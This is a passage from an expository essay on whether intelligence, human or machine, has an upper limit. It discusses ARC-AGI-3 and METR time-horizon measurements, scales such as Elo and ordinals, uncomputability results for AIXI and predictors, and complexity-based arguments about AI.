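The score gap between the setups supports Towell's point about notebooks, at least for machines. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that at the same reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8 percent with notes and 99.9 percent with preserved reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Chollet could reply that a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, so the higher score is the fair one. That seems right, but it means memory strongly affects measured efficiency, even if the definition treats memory as separate.

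ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, so ordinary first-time players are not at the limit of efficiency in these games. The score is capped, so it can't measure how far below the limit they are. On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, an agent that takes 18 and an agent that takes 2 both get 1.15. The human baseline may also understate what people can do, because the players received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for saving moves.

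The comparison also leaves out much of what Chollet's formula counts. It ignores thinking between moves and everything a model learned before the game began. That earlier learning may be substantial. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 3 matched the numbers in the grids to the correct colours, although there was no colour key or reference to ARC in the prompt. The Foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

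Models that start with much less prior knowledge do much worse. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, and it solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a newer one with 76 million parameters that reached about 36 percent on ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that the leading models owe much of their success to prior knowledge. But people also draw on a lifetime of experience, which for many includes video games.

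A better way to test Chollet's claim would be to compare people with the best possible first-time player. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules. No newcomer can beat the true minimum, and the difference between it and the best first attempt is roughly the number of actions spent exploring. But the least exploration a newcomer needs depends on what they expect. A player who happened to guess the rules correctly at first could take the shortest route immediately, while one who expected a different kind of game would waste moves.

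The best possible first-time player is therefore undefined until someone specifies how likely each game is and what the player may know at the start. Chollet proposes Core Knowledge as the starting knowledge, though he grants that nobody knows exactly what people are born with. There is no agreement on how likely each possible game should be.

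## Is there a single scale on which a ceiling could be marked?

Υ and Chollet's ratio measure different things, but each gives every agent a single number. People often assume that minds themselves fall on a single scale, with worms near the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence above them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, and point out that even forecasts of exponential growth rely on it.

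### What IQ tests can order

The best evidence for such an order comes from people. Those who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor, *g*. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan, quoted in Scientific American, is among those who dispute this. He argues that IQ tests reflect the values and conditions of their time. Many schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which almost nobody could have done a few hundred years ago, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than the adults of the past.

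Even if *g* is real, it describes how abilities vary among people. People with long arms usually have long legs, so a single measure of size describes both fairly well. That measure stops working if we include gibbons, which have very long arms, and kangaroos, which have very long legs. Similarly, people who are quick at arithmetic tend to be good at other mental tasks, but a pocket calculator is faster than any of them and can do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. A person with that score probably has many other abilities, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

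AI models may have a common factor of their own, since developers train them in similar ways. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Such an index is informative as long as newer models tend to be better at most things, but it would be less informative about a system built on different principles.

### A frontier with no single top

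Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They see no natural way to list or weight the huge number of possible goals and environments. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give a very different number. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the test divides up abilities. In a test of language, mathematics and vision, vision counts for a third of the score. If the designer splits vision into recognising objects, judging distances and reading faces, it counts for three fifths.

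This doesn't make all comparisons arbitrary. In Gopnik's example, young children learn fast but plan badly. Suppose four agents have these scores out of 10 for learning and planning.

| Agent | Learning | Planning | Total, equal weights | Total, learning × 3 | Total, planning × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 | 29 | 15 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 27 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 11 | 23 | 21 |

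B is better than D at both abilities, so B ranks above D whatever the weights. But A, B and C each come first under some weights. They are Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent here beats any of them outright, and together they form a frontier. If nobody can build anything better than these four, intelligence has a limit, because no agent can score 9 for both learning and planning. But that limit is a frontier with several agents on it, so "the most intelligent possible agent" doesn't pick out any one of them.

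An agent that scored 9 for both would be at the top under any weights, so having many abilities doesn't by itself rule out a single best agent. Whether there is one depends on whether the abilities conflict, and the conflict in children may be specific to growing brains. A machine could perhaps run one program that learns quickly and another that plans, though they would share the same computing power. The number of tasks on the list also matters. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, every agent is on the frontier, including one that does nothing.

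Voting is another way to compare agents without giving them numbers. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats agents as candidates in an election and environments as voters, each preferring the agent that earns more reward in it. Simple majority voting can produce a cycle. If three environments rank three agents as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. An ultrafilter prevents this by fixing which sets of environments count as a winning majority. But there are many ultrafilters, and choosing one is much like choosing weights.

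The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", far better than us at some things and worse at others, for as long as its design differs from ours. But a difference in design doesn't guarantee that people and AI will each be better at something. For example, a calculator works very differently from a brain, and no person is better than it at any of the sums it can do.

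Current AI does fit their description. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the best models can now complete software tasks that take a person about a week.

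### The same progress on three scales

Even an agreed ranking leaves open what numbers to attach to it, and Ord uses chess to show how much depends on this. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, s, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating that chess players use is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen to resemble an older system:

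Elo difference = 400 · log₁₀(s₁ / s₂).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. Imagine a chess program that gains 100 points every year.

| Year | Elo points gained | Strength relative to year 0 | Expected score against the year-0 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Progress is linear in the second column, exponential in the third, and levels off at a ceiling of 1 in the last. All three columns describe the same games, and Ord doubts that it is clear which scale is natural for chess, let alone for intelligence.

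A perfect chess player is the best possible on every scale, but its Elo rating depends on its opponents. If an opponent draws one game in a hundred against it and loses the rest, the Elo formula puts the perfect player about 920 points ahead. If the opponent always loses, the gap is infinite.

### How a ceiling can become infinity

Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. Strength and Elo are similar, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Expected score is not similar to either, because it can't exceed 1.

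Ord's main example is the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. If a system completes a share p of its one-hour tasks correctly, it works for an average of 1/(1 − p) hours before a task goes wrong. That is 10 hours at 90 percent reliability, 100 at 99 percent and 1,000 at 99.9 percent. If reliability reaches 100 percent on some date, the time between failures becomes infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the equations of 1916 gave an infinite value. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates and not from anything in space. Ord calls an infinity of this kind a *coordinate singularity*.

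Hutter applied the same formula to intelligence in 2012. Suppose perfect chess play has intelligence I = 1 and the best program at time t has intelligence I = t. The program's intelligence then rises steadily to 1. But if it is measured as 1/(1 − I), it goes from 2 at t = 0.5 to 1,000 at t = 0.999, and to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. On that scale, he argues, an agent at t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one at t, and a perfect agent is 1,000 times as intelligent as one at 0.001, not infinitely more intelligent.

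This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since those are just the distances on the original scale. Hutter admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous. The original scale is easier to defend for Υ, because Υ is an average of rewards. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to act like an agent with a score of 0.5 or one with 0.9. Its Υ is 0.7, halfway between them. On the rescaled version, the two agents score 2 and 10, and the coin-tosser scores 3.3, which isn't halfway. So the original scale is the right one for expected reward. But equal amounts of reward may not be equal amounts of intelligence. Hutter suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide who survives or holds power.

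Rescaling can change whether the scores have a limit, but not which agent is best or whether a best agent exists. Computable agents can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible Υ but, at least with discounted rewards, never reach it. If we instead score each of them by 1 divided by its distance from that value, every score is finite but the scores have no upper limit. People who say machine intelligence has a ceiling and people who say it can grow forever may therefore be describing the same machines on different scales.

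### METR's time horizon

The best-known scale for AI progress, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is in hours. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. If an agent has a 90 percent chance on one-hour tasks, 50 percent on eight-hour tasks and 10 percent on 64-hour tasks, its 50 percent horizon is eight hours and its 80 percent horizon is a little over two. These hours measure how long the tasks take humans, and the AI is usually several times faster.

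In January 2026, METR (2026) already had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and it later warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which was a ceiling of the test. The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

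The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. In March, METR (2026) estimated that one correction to its model might reduce the leading 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

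Equal ratios of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming equal steps, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's horizon grows quickly through the first range, some of that speed comes from using human time as the scale.

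The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR horizons, based on Epoch AI's index, with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

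Ord says that a system with an infinite horizon would do this kind of task with perfect reliability at any length. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. Strictly, a 50 percent horizon can be infinite without perfect reliability. An agent that solved 60 percent of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50 percent horizon but no 80 percent horizon.

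### Numbers that continue past infinity

Υ has a ceiling partly because it gives most of the weight to easy environments. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard proposed ranking sets of environments by difficulty and scoring an agent by the hardest set it can pass. If there is always a harder set, this scale has no maximum score.

Whole numbers can still be too few to score every agent. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) describes Hibbard's measure as a prediction contest, in which an agent's score depends on how fast the running times of the competitors it defeats grow. Suppose an agent scores i if it can defeat competitors that need up to n^i steps for a problem of size n, and another agent can defeat competitors that need 2^n steps. For any fixed i, 2^n is greater than n^i once n is large enough. When i is 10, for example, this holds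 from n = 59 onward. The second agent's score would therefore have to be higher than every whole number.

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that ordinary real numbers have the same weakness. They are *Archimedean*, meaning that enough steps of any fixed size will take you past any number. So if each agent in an endless series scores higher than the last by at least a fixed amount, their scores eventually pass the score of any other agent. But there may be an agent better than every agent in the series. In an earlier paper, Alexander imagines a master agent that designs better and better agents forever, keeping each one less intelligent than itself. If the master's score is 1, the others might get 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Because their scores are real numbers that keep rising but stay below 1, they have to level off, even if every new agent is a major improvement.

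Alexander says only that intelligence plausibly works like this. His argument is also about the distances between agents, not their order. Computable agents are countable, as programs are, so real numbers can represent any ranking of them. But real numbers can't always keep a minimum distance between agents that differ significantly.

His alternative uses *ordinals*, which continue past the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on to ω·2, and much later by ω². In Alexander (2019), *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the agent sits in an empty room and lists everything it knows, forever. Some computer programs represent ordinals. A program that prints nothing represents 0, and any other such program represents the smallest ordinal greater than all those represented by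 the programs it prints. A program that prints the program for 0 therefore represents 1, and a loop that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end represents ω.

An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all those whose programs it recognises. Compare four agents:

- One recognises only the first million programs in the series, for 0 to 999,999. Its level is 1,000,000.
- Another recognises the programs for all the whole numbers. Its level is ω, and the first agent can't reach this by learning one more program at a time, however long it continues.
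- A third also recognises the loop as a name for ω, along with the programs for ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Its level is ω·2.
- The fourth sees how to get from ω to ω·2, ω·3 and every later multiple, and recognises all the programs up to that point. Its level is ω².

This scale has no maximum for agents that a computer could run. Each such agent's level is a computable ordinal, and an agent that also knows one suitable further fact has a higher level. The levels have a least upper bound, which is the smallest ordinal that is not computable.

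The measure covers a narrow kind of knowledge, and an agent can raise its score by trusting a mathematics professor. Alexander accepts that real intelligence probably doesn't fit in a single order, and compares his measure to IQ in this respect. He also uses it to argue against an intelligence explosion. If a machine knows the program of the machine it designs, and knows that all the new machine's mathematical beliefs are true, it can write a program that prints every ordinal program the new machine recognises. This program represents an ordinal at least as high as the new machine's level, so the designer must be at a higher level than its design. But a designer can know a system's code without knowing that all its conclusions will be true, and AI developers are normally in this position. Alexander also allows that two machines could together design a more intelligent one if each kept part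 of the code secret from the other.

### Scales that stop at human level

Some measures have a ceiling because their designers wanted to know when AI would match people. On the AGI score that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, for example, 100 percent means matching a well-educated adult across a range of cognitive abilities. A full score doesn't mark a limit on intelligence, just as the bottom line of an eye chart doesn't mark a limit on eyesight. If a test weights ten abilities equally and gives no credit beyond the human level, a system that equals people at all ten gets 100 percent, and so does one that is a thousand times faster and better at each. A system that is far superhuman at nine but half as good as people at the tenth gets 95 percent.

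Google DeepMind's six levels go further, since the top one is "Superhuman". But that level has no upper boundary, so the scale can't rank two systems that have reached it. The lower levels are also defined by comparison with people. Scientific American reports that a system counts as "Emerging" AGI if it matches or slightly beats an unskilled person at many different tasks that need no physical work. As more people learn to program, a machine could drop a level without changing.

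### Proposals to cap intelligence

These questions became practical in October 2026. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that several speakers at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, said we may want to limit how intelligent future systems are allowed to become. Session rules prevented Newton from naming the speakers, who gave few details. Newton notes that a lot depends on how anyone would define and assess intelligence.

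A cap only has to separate systems above a certain line from those below it, so it needs a ranking of systems but not the distances between them. The choice of ranking still matters. In the table of four agents, a cap of 12 on the equally weighted total would ban B but allow A, the fastest learner, and C, the best planner. A cap of 8 on each ability would ban A and C but allow B. A cap on overall intelligence is the wrong tool if the worry is that a system might be dangerously good at one thing, such as designing weapons.

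A speed limit, which Newton says Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called for, does require a scale that measures the distance between levels of capability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that applies when overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Whether progress counts as twice as fast depends on the scale. If a time horizon of eight hours doubled every four months, it would grow by eight hours in the first four months and by 16 in the next four. Measured in hours, progress would be twice as fast in the second period. On a logarithmic scale, it would be twice as fast only if the horizon began to double every two months.

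Newton also lists approaches that don't require a measure of intelligence, such as limiting the computing power available to a system or the number of copies it may run. Computing power and copies are easier to count, but better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, so regulators would still have to test systems' capabilities to know where to set the limit.

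## What can no algorithm do, and what would take any algorithm too long?

Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, but there are problems that no algorithm can solve, however much power it has. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that is still going after a year might still stop later. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if H's answer is "runs forever", so H is wrong about D either way.

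### Why AIXI cannot be computed

To predict what comes next, AIXI needs the total weight of all the programs that would produce the history so far. A computer can run more and more programs side by side and add up the weights of those that have produced the history. But any program still running may produce it later, and deciding whether it will is a form of the halting problem. So the computer can never calculate how much weight is missing from its total.

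Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no other method can compute AIXI's actions either, whichever universal machine is used. Suppose a program computes AIXI's actions. A second program can use it to run an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and full reward forever once it does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, say a millionth. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so after enough rounds without reward, it expects less than a millionth of the full reward from carrying on. Doing something else is worth at least a millionth of the full reward, because this environment has fitted the evidence perfectly. AIXI should therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

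Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. The halting problem is *limit computable*, which means a program can revise its answer and eventually settle on the right one. It answers "runs forever" at first and changes its answer to "stops" if the program it is checking stops. No general method can tell whether an answer of "runs forever" is final. Leike and Hutter think a useful ideal of a perfect agent has to be at least limit computable, because otherwise a real machine can't approach it by computing for longer.

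Hutter's original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable on some universal machines. One difficulty is that a program may never establish that two actions are equally good, because estimated values that agree to a million digits may still differ at the next. The other is that the definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. This version of AIXI would therefore choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an eternity without reward over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. AIXI becomes limit computable if it counts all rewards and is allowed to fall short of the best value by some small ε. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with extra exploration that learns to act optimally on average in every computable environment is also limit computable.

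An agent can be limit computable without being computable. Leike and Hutter describe an environment with two buttons. One pays half the full reward forever. The other pays the full reward forever if a given program halts, and otherwise ends the environment. They construct a universal machine that gives this environment so much weight that any agent within 1/9 of the best value has to press the better button. Anyone who could compute such an agent's choices could solve the halting problem.

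By contrast, an agent that already knows its environment can do nearly as well as possible by ordinary computation, provided the environment is computable and never ends. It only has to look far enough ahead that later rewards hardly count. So near-optimal behaviour is uncomputable mostly because the agent has to learn which of all possible programs it is facing.

### Every predictor has a blind spot

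Solomonoff induction is simple to state and extremely powerful, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a computable method could be both simple and nearly as powerful. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor *learns* a sequence of bits if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Legg started from the fact that every computable predictor is always wrong on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its guess. That sequence can be very simple. For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It starts with 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, which makes a tie again. The sequence therefore keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

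The sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction. Random guessing doesn't help much, because the next bit can always be the one the predictor is less likely to choose, so the predictor is right about half the time or less.

So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence it fails to learn would also have a complexity below n, and would be one it was supposed to learn. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a billion coin tosses and continues with zeros.

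Legg also showed that predictors of about the minimum size exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that produce endless sequences. A predictor with h built in runs all the programs of up to n bits side by side and waits until h of them have produced one more bit than it has seen. It then predicts the next bit from one whose output matches the bits seen so far. Programs that produce only finite sequences eventually drop out, and the program that produces the sequence being predicted is among those that remain. Writing down h takes about n bits. No program can calculate h from n, because that would give a predictor simpler than the theorem allows.

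Beyond some value of n, it is impossible to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Suppose that some consistent system of mathematics contained such a proof for n equal to one billion. A short program could go through every possible proof in order until it found one, then print the predictor. The program would need only the rules of the system and the number one billion, which takes about 30 bits to write. But the predictor would have a complexity of about a billion bits, and a short program can't print anything that complex. Legg estimates that, under reasonable choices, such proofs become impossible when n is around 1,000. He expects work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental, along with work on agents that act, because they have to predict rewards.

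There is also no best computable predictor. The predictor that guesses the more common bit can be improved by adding a rule to predict 1, 0, 1, 0 for as long as the history fits that pattern. The new version learns the alternating sequence, which the old one couldn't. It also learns everything the old one did, because any other sequence eventually breaks the pattern, and from then on the two versions make the same predictions. Every computable predictor can be improved in this way, so for each one there is another that learns everything it learns and more. This result holds for any weighting of the sequences.

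These theorems matter less in practice than they may seem to, because the obstacle to predicting any sequence we are likely to meet is time. Legg proved that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute for all large enough n. Only sequences that are practically impossible to generate therefore require a complex predictor. But the short program tries every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so predicting the 101st bit could take about 6 × 10^60 steps.

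### Can anyone certify a general intelligence?

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks and a budget, and argues that no procedure can certify it. He relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

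Suppose an algorithm could always determine whether an agent is an AGI. For any program q, we could build an agent that runs q first and then behaves exactly like a known AGI. This agent is an AGI if q stops, but not if q runs forever, because it never gets past q. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Majumdar concludes that an AI can't certify its own generality or that of a successor, and that plans for self-improvement that depend on such certificates are "ill-posed".

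But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have a budget, and Majumdar doesn't explain how the theorem carries over to them. If an agent has one minute to act, anyone can find out whether it finishes running q by waiting out the minute. If every run must stop within the budget and the weights of the tasks are computable, a computer could in principle calculate an agent's average score as precisely as desired. It could then tell whether the agent passes, except perhaps when the score is exactly the pass mark.

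Even with no limit on computing resources, the theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every possible agent. Engineers could still prove things about an agent they had designed to be easy to check, or use a test that sometimes returns "unknown". An AI could also improve itself using tests that are usually right, though it would risk approving a bad successor.

Ordinary testing can establish a lot if the tasks are a random sample from the distribution that matters. An agent with a 1 percent failure rate on that distribution has only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 random tasks in a row, so 300 passes are good evidence of a lower failure rate. Majumdar also argues that no finite sample can settle the question for every distribution. He is right about borderline cases, since no test of fixed size can reliably distinguish a failure rate just under the permitted level from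 one just over it. But if the permitted rate is 5 percent, an agent that fails at that rate would pass all 300 tasks only about twice in ten million attempts. The more serious weakness of testing is that it provides little evidence about tasks from a different distribution, or about disasters too rare to appear in the sample.

### Are people exempt?

Some philosophers have argued that results of this kind limit machines but not people. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can express true statements that it can't prove. His example was a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that the statement is true, so the human mind must be more than a formal system.

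The argument requires the person to know that the system is consistent. We can prove only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. Nobody knows whether something as complicated as a brain or a large AI model is consistent. A newer version of the argument rests on the assumption that people can trust an AI never to make a false claim, which lets them answer questions that the AI has to leave open. But their advantage comes from this extra assumption, and another machine could use it too.

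Legg's construction also works on people. A computer that could simulate someone's guesses could produce a sequence that the person always guessed wrong. People would be exempt only if the brain did something uncomputable, and Gödel's theorem gives no evidence that it does.

### Modelling an equal

AIXI considers only computable environments, which can't contain a second AIXI. Game theorists call the more general difficulty the grain-of-truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that each assigns some probability to what the others actually do. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best response for a player who is unsure which strategies in the set the others are using. The set of all computable strategies isn't enough,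 because the best response to a mixture of all of them may not be computable.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The players cannot both predict each other's choice with certainty. If they could, the first would match the second's choice while the second chose the opposite of the first's, and the coins would have to both match and differ.

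The solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves, and it may answer at random when a definite answer would make itself false. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A fixed yes or no would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program is equally likely to output 1 or 0, and neither answer is an error. In matching pennies, this corresponds to both players tossing their coins, which is the best either can do against a good opponent.

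*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used such oracles to construct a class of environments that can contain other agents as powerful as the one modelling them. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that the earlier work didn't correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supply one. In a known game repeated forever, their players come to play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In an unknown game, agents can get the same result by picking a hypothesis at random, favouring more probable ones, and acting for a while as if it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to agents that also predict their own actions, so that each can model what the others think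 about what it thinks, and so on without end.

The strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct are all limit computable, as is the near-optimal version of AIXI. So adding equally capable agents doesn't raise the ideal's level of uncomputability above what not knowing the environment already required. It does change what "best" means, because each player's best strategy now depends on what the others do.

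### Possible but slow

Most problems that people want to solve are computable, so the practical question is how long they take to solve. Computer scientists measure this by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, a problem of size 100 takes 10 microseconds with a method that needs n² steps, and about 40 trillion years with one that needs 2^n.

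| Size n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About a millionth of a second | 1 second |
| 60 | About 4 millionths of a second | 37 years |
| 90 | About 8 millionths of a second | 39 billion years |

Some methods take n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and others take 2^n. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could solve problems about 32 times larger with an n² method, but could add only about 10 to n with a 2^n method.

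The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. An example is whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home within 1,000 kilometres. Checking a route only requires adding up the distances, but 20 cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different round trips. In 1971, Stephen Cook introduced the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. If so, anything easy to check would be easy to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treats the question as open.

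Some problems provably need exponential time, whether or not P equals NP. One is finding perfect moves in chess as the board grows, with the rules extended in the usual way.

### A proof that learning to be human-like takes too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

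They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw samples from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour, and has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that behaves in a human-like way. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The program must satisfy

Pr(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε,

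where ε may shrink as the situations get larger, but not faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of their size. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like, random replies succeed 1 percent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The engineer's method doesn't even have to find such a program every time. If a standard this low is out of reach, real human-like AI must be harder still.

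The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given sample inputs with yes-or-no answers, and promised that either a short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can tell which is true. But an efficient method for solving the engineer's problem could. If it found a program that beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it kept failing, none would. So under the same assumptions, no efficient method can solve the engineer's problem.

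Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D changes meaning between the description of the problem, where it is the distribution of human behaviour, and the proof, where it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn from human behaviour but fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. It then couldn't be used to decide the intractable problem, and there would be no contradiction.

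Guerzhoy shows that if the proof were sound, the same steps would also prove that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The argument only needs the labels substituted for human behaviour. Computers have classified these photographs since 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

This objection seems decisive. The theorem shows that no efficient method can learn from every kind of data, which theorists had known since the 1980s. To reach the stronger conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. But human behaviour has a lot of structure, which a learner with suitable built-in assumptions can use. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess.

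Guerzhoy argues that the proof can't be repaired by pointing out that people can follow complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message by hand. He accepts that no learner could predict the encrypted text if its data lacked the secret key. But no person without the key could predict it either, and the problem may become easy if the data include the instructions and intermediate steps. He claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned efficiently, and doesn't claim to have shown that it can.

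### Does worst-case difficulty limit AI?

A more modest argument is that machines can match people but can't get far ahead, because the important problems are exponentially hard. Ramez Naam suggested that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The writer Gwern answers in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could produce an equally intelligent mind by copying itself.

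Gwern points out that the argument assumes, among other things, that real tasks are as hard as the worst case. Results about NP usually concern methods that always find an exact answer, even for the hardest input. In practice, an approximate answer is often enough. Researchers have solved travelling-salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can manage well if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

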